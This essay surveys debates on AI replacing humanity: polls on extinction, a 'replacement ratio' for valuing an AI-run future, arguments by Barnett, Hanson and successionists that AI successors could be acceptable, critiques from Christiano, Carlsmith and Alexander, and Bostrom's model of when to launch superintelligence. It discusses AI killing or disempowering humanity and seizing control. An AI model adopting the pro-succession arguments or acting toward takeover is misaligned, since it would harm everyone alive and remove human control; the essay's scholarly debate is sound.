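Almost anyone will rank extinction as the worst outcome. The researchers wanted to know whether the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead was larger than the step from 80 per cent dead to extinction. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second another 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only those deaths will find the first step worse. To find extinction "uniquely bad", a person has to care about something else that it destroys, such as all later generations.

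Participants thought that extinction should be prevented, but only a minority found it uniquely bad. More did when asked about the extinction of an animal species. The share also rose when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, which suggests that the thought of billions of deaths had drawn attention away from the future.

More people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and most did when the researchers described the future that humanity would lose as a utopia. People therefore seem to care how good the future would be, not just whether there are humans in it. But the experiments compared human survival with human extinction, so they don't show whether a flourishing civilisation of AI minds would make extinction seem less bad.

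### Whether most people are longtermists

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argues that most people are not longtermists, meaning that they do not give the very long-term future great moral weight. He cites Schubert and colleagues, who concluded that when asked in the most straightforward way, participants "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". He also points to falling birth rates, to how people discount the future in financial decisions, and to carbon emissions that keep rising despite decades of debate. Barnett accepts that most people care somewhat about humanity's future, but doubts that they care about it more than about getting Alzheimer's disease or losing their parents.

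The experiments support Barnett's view of people's first reactions. If most people were longtermists, they would hardly need a prompt to notice that extinction prevents all future lives. What they would answer after reflection is less clear, and Barnett considers it speculative. The prompt may have reminded participants of something they cared about or hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. A description of a dying parent and a cure that arrives a year too late might shift opinion just as far the other way.

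His evidence from behaviour is weaker. A couple may have only one child and still badly want humanity to survive, because a second child would make almost no difference to whether it does. Emissions can rise even if everyone worries about the climate, because each country keeps the benefits of the fuel it burns while the whole world shares the damage. Retirement saving mostly reflects how people value their own future, not other people's.

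Barnett is probably right that few people are committed longtermists, but that doesn't mean they would accept a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives. Participants in the experiments didn't have to give up anything for the future, and extinction would also kill everyone they love.

### How much risk people would accept

AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed about policy, but not about acceptable risk. When asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. These answers don't show how much risk the researchers would accept, since someone might choose a faster pace whether she thinks the risk is tiny or thinks it is large and worth taking.

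The polls of the public also don't show what risk of extinction people would accept for longer or better lives. To measure this, pollsters would have to state both the danger and the benefit. For example, they could ask people to choose between launching an AI next year, with a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone and otherwise a cure for ageing, and launching it in twenty years, with the risk reduced to 1 per cent. Pollsters could give different people different numbers to find the point at which most of them switch. They would also need to ask separately about risks to oneself and risks to everyone, because a man with terminal cancer might take a 20 per cent chance of dying in surgery but refuse to impose the same chance of death on his grandchildren.

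A poll about AI replacing humanity would need similar care, because people who reject the idea may be objecting only to the killing. Pollsters could describe a case in which nobody dies early and humans gradually choose to have no more children, then vary whether the AI minds that remain are conscious and whether humans chose them as successors. People who object to every version probably care about the human lineage itself, while those who object only when the minds are unconscious seem to care more about whether anyone is left to enjoy the future.

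Good polls would help governments that want public consent before a launch, but they wouldn't settle what is right. A majority can be mistaken about the odds or indifferent to a minority's interests. Polls also can't include the people who would live after a successful launch, or never live because of a failed one.

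## Moral arguments about a future without humans

People who object to AI replacing humanity may object to the killing of everyone now alive, to the world that would follow, or to both. If AI systems killed everyone, eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. Nearly everyone in the debate calls that terrible, including most of those who would welcome AI successors. The two sides disagree about how much a world run by those successors would be worth.

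### The replacement ratio

The replacement ratio, *r*, is the value of a future run by AI that displaced humans, divided by the value of a future steered by humans or by successors they chose. An empty universe is worth zero on this scale, and the human-steered future is worth one. The ratio does not count the deaths of people alive at the takeover, which are a separate loss.

| Value of *r* | What it means | An example |
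|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | The AI future is better than the human-steered one | AI minds live richer lives than people would have, and there are more of them |
| Near 1 | The two are about equally good | AI minds differ from us but flourish as much as our descendants would have |
| Near 0 | The AI future is hardly better than an empty universe | Machines run mines and factories for ever, and none of them feels anything |
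| Below 0 | The AI future is worse than an empty universe | An AI controls its workers through pain and has no reason to care that they suffer |

If AI takes over, the future loses a fraction 1 − *r* of its value, where *r* is the value of the future after a takeover divided by its value without one. The loss is a tenth at *r* = 0.9 and the whole value at *r* = 0. At *r* = −0.5, the loss is one and a half times that from an asteroid that left no survivors.

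Nobody knows which AI future would follow, so any estimate of *r* is an average over the possible futures. Suppose someone sees a 50 per cent chance that the AI civilisation would feel nothing, a 40 per cent chance that it would be 0.8 times as good as the human-steered future, and a 10 per cent chance that it would be as bad as the human future would have been good. Her *r* is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.22. Someone else with the same moral views could put *r* at 0.7 because he expects a different kind of AI.

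The ratio *r* makes sense only if the human-steered future has positive value. Humans already run factory farms, and they might treat conscious AI no better than farmed animals. If the human future were worth −10 and the AI future −20, *r* would equal 2 even though the AI future would be worse.

### Barnett's argument from replacement

Matthew Barnett, who doubts that most people are longtermists, also argues that many longtermists misunderstand their own reasons for wanting to delay AI. In 2025 he set out what he takes to be the usual case among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible:

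1. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while a delay only postpones that value a little. Even a tiny cut in the risk therefore justifies a long delay.
2. Delaying AI gives safety researchers more time, which cuts the risk that AI will kill or disempower humanity.
3. Delaying AI is therefore worth the cost to people alive today.

Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life, because nobody would be left to build a later civilisation. But AI systems that killed us could then settle the galaxy and fill it with minds. The first step therefore applies to an AI takeover only if the AI civilisation would be worth much less than ours. A utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, can't establish that merely from the fact that the new minds aren't human. Barnett infers that the usual case rests on an unstated preference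 for the human species as a category, which he calls speciesist.

Barnett compares an AI takeover with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. Everyone alive today will die, and the values that only they hold will die with them. New people will run the world, and we don't usually call that a catastrophe for the future. Barnett thinks it isn't obvious that silicon successors would be much worse, though he stresses that it would not be "fine if everyone died".

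He grants that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay on the ground that AI would lack consciousness or cause immense suffering, but he objects that people who favour delay seldom defend such a premise with evidence. If he is right, the usual case for delay is incomplete, but that doesn't show that *r* is close to 1. Good reasons to think that *r* is low would supply the missing premise.

### Replies about values and the burden of proof

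Several readers tried to supply a moral argument against a future controlled by AI. One argued that our own values are our only guide to what is good, and that AI systems will probably care about other things, so a world they control will be worse by our standards.

Barnett asked whose standards these were, since an individual, the present generation and the species over all time may want different things. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. The reader answered that people share genes and culture with the next generation, so they can expect to share most of its values, but they can't expect this of AI. Barnett replied that the AI systems we actually build will learn from human data, so they won't be random minds with no connection to us.

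The North American comparison is a good reply to anyone who favours humans just because they are called human, but the reader was predicting what successors would build. Someone who values friendship has reason to expect less of it in a world whose rulers don't care about it, whatever their species. Learning from human data doesn't settle whether AI would care, because it could understand a value without holding it, as a con man can understand trust without valuing it.

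The same reader argued that people have duties to later generations because they inherited institutions and promises from earlier ones, and so have no right to hand later generations' influence to AI. Barnett finds it odd to rank the species above its members, and compares this to a nationalist who puts the nation above its citizens. The comparison isn't quite fair to the reader, who was talking about what we owe to future people rather than to the species, though on the person-affecting view most of those people have no claim on us.

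Another reader thought that Barnett had reversed the burden of proof, because he had offered no evidence for the strong claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as ours. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse, and that the sensible response is to suspend judgement.

A government deciding whether to delay AI can't suspend judgement, because launching and waiting both commit it to some view of the risk. Being unsure whether *r* is above or below 1 doesn't imply that it averages 1. Humans who stay in control can still hand over to AI minds if they later discover that these would make better successors, but they can't take control back once AI has seized it by force. The definition of *r* includes successors that humans choose, so if humans used the option to hand over well, *r* could hardly exceed 1.

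In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett doubts that humans would use the future well, because few people want to fill the universe with happy minds. Most spend their money on themselves and their families, and people bring other conscious creatures into existence mainly for food. People also like to preserve wild places, whereas an AI without that preference might build data centres there for vast numbers of conscious AI minds. A utilitarian might then prefer the AI's choices, which is the main argument for an *r* above 1. The argument depends on the AI wanting those minds to exist, or creating them for some other purpose and treating them well.

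### Preferring humans openly

One can also accept Barnett's diagnosis and keep the preference. One reader replied that he simply valued human civilisation more than an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Barnett agreed that this is coherent, but denied that it is utilitarian or that most people feel it strongly. He offered a choice between two scenarios. In the first, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, after which a new set of biological humans takes over. He suspected that most people would choose the first.

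They probably would, but the scenarios differ both in how present people live and die and in who succeeds them. In a fairer test, everyone would get the same hundred good years in each scenario, and only the successors would differ. Many people might then choose humans, and we would learn more about *r* from the result.

Erik Hoel goes further in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. His basic moral principle is that our obligations to the future depend on whether it is recognisably human. He argues that the more minds differ from ours, the less we can judge what is good or bad for them, and he asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. This is a good reason to be very unsure about *r*, but a weaker reason to set it at zero, because a life can go well even if nobody today could tell.

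### Consciousness and what it would add

If a civilisation's members feel nothing, on most views nothing can be good or bad for them. Barnett notes that some utilitarians disagree, because they count the satisfaction of preferences even if no one experiences it. On other views, whether *r* can be much above zero depends largely on whether the civilisation's members are conscious.

One view is that only biological brains can be conscious. If so, neither a trained AI nor an upload has experiences, however clever its conversation. An upload might complain of a headache, but it would only be a simulation of a conscious person and would feel no pain, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. The same ratio would therefore also be near zero for a future in which uploads displaced biological humans. The argument doesn't apply to genetically altered descendants, because they would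 still have biological brains.

If the biological view is right, a future that humans steered could also have less value than it seemed to. If people freely chose uploading until 99 per cent of minds were uploads, nearly all the happiness in that future would be only apparent, because the uploads would not be conscious. Asking them wouldn't reveal the problem, since an accurate copy would say that it was conscious whether or not it was.

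The main alternative, functionalism, holds that a mind is conscious because of how it processes information, whatever it is made of. An upload that processes information exactly as a conscious person does would then be conscious too. Barnett thinks sophisticated AI would probably be conscious under leading functionalist theories, such as global workspace theory, on which a mind is conscious of the information it broadcasts to many of its parts at once. He adds that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If so, consciousness may not be rare. But octopuses and humans both have neurons, so the example doesn't help decide between functionalism and the biological view.

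Even if functionalism is true, *r* need not equal 1. An AI might do its work using processes that don't produce experience. It might be conscious but miserable, or it might be a single conscious mind directing trillions of unconscious machines. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI civilisation is conscious, and that its members would live as well as the people they replaced but be only a quarter as numerous. On a view that adds up welfare, *r* is then 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2.

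*Morally valuable post-human futures?* makes a case for giving a future without humans a value near zero. Suppose we call an AI happy whenever it gets what its reward function, the score it acts to raise, specifies. A "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that wants only to turn everything into paperclips, would then be happy in a universe of paperclips. But by the same definition, an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain" would be happy when set to "pleasure", and nobody cares what happens to the switch. The post proposes valuing other minds to the extent that they resemble our own.

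The switch shows that satisfying a goal isn't enough for welfare, but similarity is a poor replacement. Even by the post's own account, it would make an American treat someone in sub-Saharan Africa as slightly less conscious than a fellow American. A commenter added that, on the same principle, a species without humour would wrongly dismiss jokes as worthless. Similarity to ourselves may be useful evidence that another mind is conscious without being what makes its experiences matter.

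It is also unclear whether anyone would build conscious successors. Barnett expects economic efficiency to decide this in both futures, because companies will build whichever minds do the work most cheaply. He infers that aligned AI wouldn't lead to more consciousness than unaligned AI. Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate on this between Hanson and Katja Grace. Hanson suggested that AI makers could add an "experience module" cheaply, and that buyers would pay at least 5 per cent more for an assistant or a cook that had one. Grace thought buyers might prefer a cook without feelings. If she is right, markets alone could produce an economy of unconscious AIs even under human ownership, though people who still controlled their governments could outlaw it.

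### People who welcome AI successors

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to a Business Insider account that Scott Alexander repeats in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The roboticist Hans Moravec had expressed a similar view decades earlier, describing intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), has urged people to prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it.

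*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a critical essay, distinguishes two kinds of succession that people might welcome. In "control" succession, AI makes the decisions but humans may live on. In "experiential" succession, only AI minds are left to feel anything. A person could accept an incorruptible AI government but be appalled by a world without people.

Daniel Faggella, in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, describes his interview series as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He calls such a being a "worthy successor" and the quality it should expand "potentia". According to a critical essay, he thinks that human happiness, love and meaning are small compared with what is possible, and that the hope of keeping humans in charge is a fantasy.

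The essay objects that people looking for one ultimate quality usually pick something that becomes absurd when taken to its limit. For example, random noise has the greatest complexity by one standard measure. The essay also imagines a stranger offering to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of every feature the forest's owner can name. The owner may be right to refuse, because the list of features probably misses something.

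Commenters thought the essay had unfairly made its opponents look foolish. One described a much better forest, with climbable trees as tall as redwoods and no mosquitoes, and pointed out that today's American forests are what loggers left. Another read Faggella as asking what kind of process should shape the future, without assuming that AI must replace people. The exchange makes it plausible that better successors than us could exist, but it gives no reason to expect that the first AI able to take control would be one of them.

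The essay's own answer is that people may defend their place in the world without proving that they are the best possible use of it. A commenter replied that AI companies could use the same argument to defend their business plans, and an AI could use it to claim the whole universe. Defending oneself is easier to justify than expanding in ways that harm others, but the essay would need a rule like this to explain why people may keep their place and an AI may not seize it.

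### Are AIs our descendants?

Hanson claims in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that future AIs of human ability will be "literally our descendants". He defines a person's genes as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says developers are now teaching AI to value laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and that AI will pass these on when it builds more AI. Hanson concludes that fearing AI for its strangeness is an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favours those who favour their descendants.

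He compares such fear to banning space travel because people in space might one day outnumber those on Earth. Everyone's descendants could help settle space, so people on Earth today have no rival group to oppose. He argues that AIs will likewise be our descendants, spreading into a larger space of possible minds.

The claim that AIs would "literally" be our descendants depends on Hanson's wide definition of a gene. Suppose that alien invaders adopted much of our culture and taught it to their young. They would carry many of our cultural genes, but few people would call them our descendants or feel better about the invasion. Natural selection is also a poor guide to what is right, since it has favoured plenty of cruelty. The comparison with space works best if AI expands peacefully into new territory and nobody on Earth loses anything.

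### Whether values would drift anyway

Hanson's harder challenge is that human values would change beyond recognition even without AI. In the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson lists changes that would have upset ancient people, including the loss of their gods, less respect for elders, and more concern for romance than for family duty. He thinks competition and changing circumstances caused most of these changes, and that argument caused very few. If each generation kept 99 per cent of the previous generation's values, about 37 per cent would remain after 100 generations and less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000.

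Grace suspects that people have mostly changed how they get what they want, while a core of what they want, such as enjoying their lives, has stayed much the same. Hanson replies that ancient people cared less about happiness than we do, and that we often can't tell which of our own goals are fundamental. Grace accepts this but is fairly sure that a world where a number in a ledger keeps growing and nobody experiences anything would lack whatever she values.

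The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly content with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributes this to something consistent in how biological humans adapt. If he is right, human values drift only within certain limits, which might not apply to AI. But the evidence covers a few thousand years of people with nearly the same brains, and it may not apply to descendants who redesign their brains.

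The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's case in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. On this account, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder and to have values that leave the future worthless. Hanson denies both, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice against outsiders. Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear, such as a neighbour's enthusiasm for murder. He also thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AI will have human-like values because companies train it for human jobs, and that laws would still restrain AI once it had most of the military power because they restrain it today.

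Carlsmith then supposes that Hanson is right about drift, and that our descendants' values would horrify us even after full reflection. He argues that this gives anyone who cares about the future a reason to exert more control over it. Hanson replies, in effect, that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith considers this the wrong test, because almost any being is glad to have its values, even one that loves causing pain. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they did not fix our values. Aristotle defended slavery, but if he could have been convinced it was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

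Carlsmith still feels uneasy about shaping later people's values, and he doesn't want to make today's opinions permanent. Hanson thinks such control is neither feasible nor fair. He fears that a civilisation able to prevent unwelcome change would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay there.

Drift can raise *r* without making the AI future any better. Suppose the human-steered future would be worth 100 without drift and the AI future 10, so that *r* is 0.1. If drift reduces the value of the human-steered future to 20, *r* rises to 0.5. Less value is then at stake in a takeover, but both futures are bad, and slowing the drift becomes worthwhile in its own right.

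The possibility that our descendants will slowly drift into something very different doesn't make an abrupt and violent replacement acceptable. Everyone dies eventually, but murder is still terrible because it takes away the years the victim would have had. Slow change also gives each generation a chance to notice and reverse mistakes, as happened with slavery, and a sudden takeover removes that chance. Even if drift led to minds as strange as any AI, people could have lived good lives for thousands of years first.

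### What an acceptable successor would need

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth zero and the aligned future one, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor needs an *r* of about 0.9 or more. Pressed for a guess, Christiano said that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, which gives an *r* of about 0.25. He added that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

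Christiano is wary of comparing AI to our children. In a passage quoted in Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. Barnett replies that the automated company might enjoy doing this. To him, a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch seems no nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip, yet the person gets real satisfaction from the watch.

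Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter much more than its own experiences, because its preferences determine what it does with the universe. If it doesn't aim at good lives, he expects few to appear by accident. His disagreement with Barnett on this point may be the most important one about the size of *r*. Barnett's argument relies on welfare arising as a by-product of minds pursuing their goals, and an AI civilisation with many minds would produce more of it than one with few. But producers usually cut unnecessary by-products, so his argument is strongest if satisfaction is an unavoidable part of intelligent action.

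Christiano illustrates a good successor with a plan he admits is implausible. Programmers simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They test whether its members are kind, including whether they would give a decent civilisation of strangers the same chance, and hand them control if they pass. These beings might do well with the universe even though nobody designed them to share our goals. Readers pointed out that the test would be hard, because the programmers would have to predict how the beings would behave with far more power than they had ever had.

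A being can deserve moral concern without being fit to run the world. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a summary of Christiano's essay, uses the example of animals, which many people think deserve consideration because they can suffer. We owe a cow protection from pain but not a role in government. Likewise, if an AI turned out to be conscious, its owners might have to treat it well, but its consciousness would not be a reason to give it control of the planet. Christiano still prefers building aligned AI to searching for an unaligned AI that would be a good successor.

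In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander imagines one future in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we couldn't understand, and remember their human ancestors fondly. In another, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases all trace of them. He expects something in between. He would be more willing to accept successors that were conscious, lived as individuals instead of a hive mind, and cared about art, science and philosophy. Even very capable AI could lack some of these traits, since a machine would have to study physics to make better paperclips but would not need music.

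He doubts that people could avoid the choice by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Human–AI hybrids might similarly outperform AI alone for a time, but he expects that period to end before merging becomes possible.

Even if the successors met all his conditions, Alexander would object to their killing people and taking their resources. He imagines that astronomers detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than we are, and have hopes and dreams of their own. He thinks that even Larry Page would fight them, and that this would be no more prejudiced than Native Americans not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty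 and property, and that successors who violated those rights would be less superior than they believed.

This condition concerns how the successors come to power, so it applies whatever the value of *r*. A strict utilitarian who thought *r* was well above 1 might have to conclude that the better future outweighed eight billion deaths. Someone who believes in rights can agree about the future's value and still reject the killing, just as they can hold that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others. A peaceful handover would avoid the conflict, since the same successors could inherit the galaxy after people had lived out their lives. Alexander doesn't expect acceptable successors to appear by default. He thinks making them would take the same kind of work as making AI that people could trust to decide humanity's fate.

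## Bostrom's model of when people alive today should accept the risk

If only people alive today count, the case for launching superintelligence soon depends on whether it would give them longer and better lives than waiting, regardless of how good a world run by AI would be. Bostrom tries to calculate this in his February 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and considers only what he calls mundane considerations, meaning those most educated people would not find outlandish. He leaves out the moral status of digital minds, simulated worlds and aliens, which he thinks are important but likely to obscure simpler points. His formulas therefore do not include the replacement ratio.

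Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but his heart may fail first. The disease stands for ageing and everything else that kills people, and the surgeon's skill stands for what safety researchers have learned by the launch date. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, which Bostrom finds misleading because people who refuse to build it are not safe either.

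### Launching now or never

In the simplest case, the only choices are to launch today or never. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives them another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

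(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. At 97 per cent, launching gives an expected 42 years, compared with 40 without launching.

The general condition also allows for a change in how good life is:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the hazard rate (the chance of dying per year) without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. If the hazard is constant, remaining life expectancy is 1/*m*, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an *m*₀ of 2.5 per cent and an *m*₁ of about 0.07 per cent. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it.

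| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Later life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The table gives the highest risk at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy. In the second row, superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it fails to stop ageing. The 97 per cent threshold therefore depends on a cure for ageing and on people valuing a year in the distant future as much as a year now.

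### What impatience does to the threshold

Pure time preference, ρ, reduces the value of later years in the same way as an extra risk of death. If the annual risk of death is constant at *m*, the discounted length of remaining life is 1/(*m* + ρ). At ρ = 3 per cent, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years is discounted to about 18 years, and one of 1,400 years to about 33. A successful launch then gives less than twice as much discounted life, instead of 35 times as much, and the threshold falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold is about 72 per cent.

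Bostrom doesn't state these two thresholds, but they follow from his assumptions and fit his tables. In the tables, when research never reduces the risk and ρ is 3 per cent, launching is the better choice at a 20 per cent risk, and never launching is better at 50 per cent. If later life is twice as good, launching is better at 50 per cent but not at 80 per cent.

### How long to wait

Waiting makes sense if researchers can use the time to reduce the risk. A simple rule shows how long. Suppose that someone's chance of dying is *m* per year, and that *p*(*t*), the risk that a launch at time *t* kills everyone, falls at a rate *k*. To enjoy the long life after a launch, she must survive the wait and the launch must succeed. The chance of both is:

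e^(−*m* × *t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

A little more waiting raises this chance in proportion to *kp*, because the launch becomes safer, and lowers it in proportion to *m*(1 − *p*), because she may die first. The chance is highest when the two are equal:

*p* = *m*/(*k* + *m*)

With *m* at 2.5 per cent and *k* at 10 per cent a year, she should launch when the risk has fallen to 20 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, another year's research initially removes about 5 percentage points of risk, while the possibility of dying during that year lowers her chance of benefiting by only about 1.25 points. When the risk reaches 20 per cent, after about nine years, both effects are about 2 points.

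Bostrom's formula also counts the years she lives while waiting, and gives a wait of 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Some readers objected that his figure of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch was arbitrary. The figure greatly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, but it barely changes how long to wait. With a million years instead, the formula still gives 9.1 years.

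| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These are Bostrom's best waiting times without discounting. When research is very fast, the job is soon done. When it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths, so people should launch even at a 50 per cent risk. The longest waits come from high starting risks and fairly slow progress. (For a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, the paper prints 14.3 years again, but the formula gives about 31, so this looks like a misprint.)

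The next table shows how impatience changes the wait for a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year.

| Pure time preference | Wait if later life is as good as now | Wait if later life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

All of these figures come from Bostrom's tables except 9.2, which follows from his formula. They quantify the two effects of impatience described earlier. Impatience favours delay if later life is only longer, and haste if it is also sufficiently better.

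Impatience favours haste only if life would improve enough, and the improvement needed depends on how fast research reduces the risk. By the same formula, life must become about 1.2 times as good if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but 3.4 times as good if it falls by 1 per cent a year. Slow research means launching at a much higher risk, so the danger of immediate death weighs more heavily against the better life.

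### Deaths come later than the model assumes

A constant 2.5 per cent annual risk of death doesn't fit Bostrom's own count of deaths. If 170,000 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each day, the chance of dying is about 0.76 per cent a year. At 2.5 per cent a year, about 560,000 people would die each day.

Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but a constant risk of death with that average puts too many deaths in the next few years. Most people die old, so relatively few of those alive today will die in the next decade. The constant risk therefore makes a short wait look more harmful than it is.

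If the hazard stayed at 0.76 per cent, the simple rule would be to launch when the risk falls to about 7 per cent instead of 20 per cent. Reducing the risk from 50 per cent to that level takes about 20 years. But the hazard will rise as people now alive grow older, so 20 years is too long to wait. In the middle row of the next table, the hazard starts at 0.76 per cent and rises by about 3.7 per cent of its value each year, which keeps average remaining life at 40 years.

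| Chance of dying per year | Wait from a 50% risk | Wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% throughout | 9 years | None |
| 0.76%, then rising | 15 years | 8 years |
| 0.76% throughout | 20 years | 10 years |

The middle row is only an illustration, since real death rates don't rise so smoothly, but it shows that this assumption matters more than most of the paper's refinements. The effect is smaller when research is fast. If the risk started at 50 per cent and researchers halved it every year, even a hazard fixed at 0.76 per cent would lengthen the wait only from about four years to five and a half.

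Bostrom's appendices don't solve the problem, because none of them models ageing. He keeps the mortality hazard at 2.5 per cent in nearly all of them, and in the one on changing mortality he lets it change once, when a system ready to launch first exists.

The undiscounted threshold of 97 per cent depends only on average remaining life, so it stays the same however deaths are spread over time. The discounted threshold of 44 per cent would fall to about 28 per cent if everyone died exactly 40 years from now, and the true figure probably lies between the two.

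### Aversion to risk

Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die today or live twice as long. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. His main formula for the value of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years is:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

A higher γ (gamma) means more aversion to risk. Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value from health economics. One case assumes that ρ is 3 per cent, that life after launch is twice as good, and that the risk falls by a tenth each year. In that case, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the starting risk is 50 per cent. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, it changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years.

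Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results, but the values he tests imply a fairly high tolerance for risk. With a risk-aversion parameter, γ, of 0.26, someone would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double her remaining discounted life. Even at 0.35, the highest value he tries, she would accept 36 per cent. She would refuse a 10 per cent chance of death for the same gain only if γ were about 0.85 or higher. Health economists mostly study lifespans of ordinary length, so their estimates may also be a poor guide to the risks people would take to gain centuries of life.

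### A short pause once the system exists

In the model so far, the risk falls at a steady rate. But Bostrom expects the most useful safety research to happen just after a system capable of superintelligence exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easier problems.

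In Bostrom's main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. The risk nearly halves in the first 1.3 years. At 5 per cent a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

Suppose the system is five years away, the risk today is 50 per cent, and researchers reduce it by 5 per cent a year until then. In Bostrom's model, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. The best pause is less than four months if the risk today is 5 per cent, and five years if it is 95 per cent.

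If people could also speed up development, Bostrom's best plan in the 50 per cent case would be to build the system at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch it five years sooner, but at a risk of about 26 per cent instead of 20.

The strategy depends on the windfall, which Bostrom supports with reasoning rather than measurements. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little is consistent with his reasoning. But if companies rushed to build the system and competitors then made them skip the pause, people would take the extra risk without getting the benefit.

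Bostrom also considers what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. In this version, the risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by a fifth, and the system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that point. Before any tests, the average risk is 50 per cent. If researchers could test the system immediately, a pass would lower that average to about 20 per cent and a failure would raise it to about 80 per cent.

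The best plan is then to launch after good test results and wait after bad ones, instead of fixing a date in advance. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing moves the average launch date by up to two years in either direction. In one scenario, it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent.

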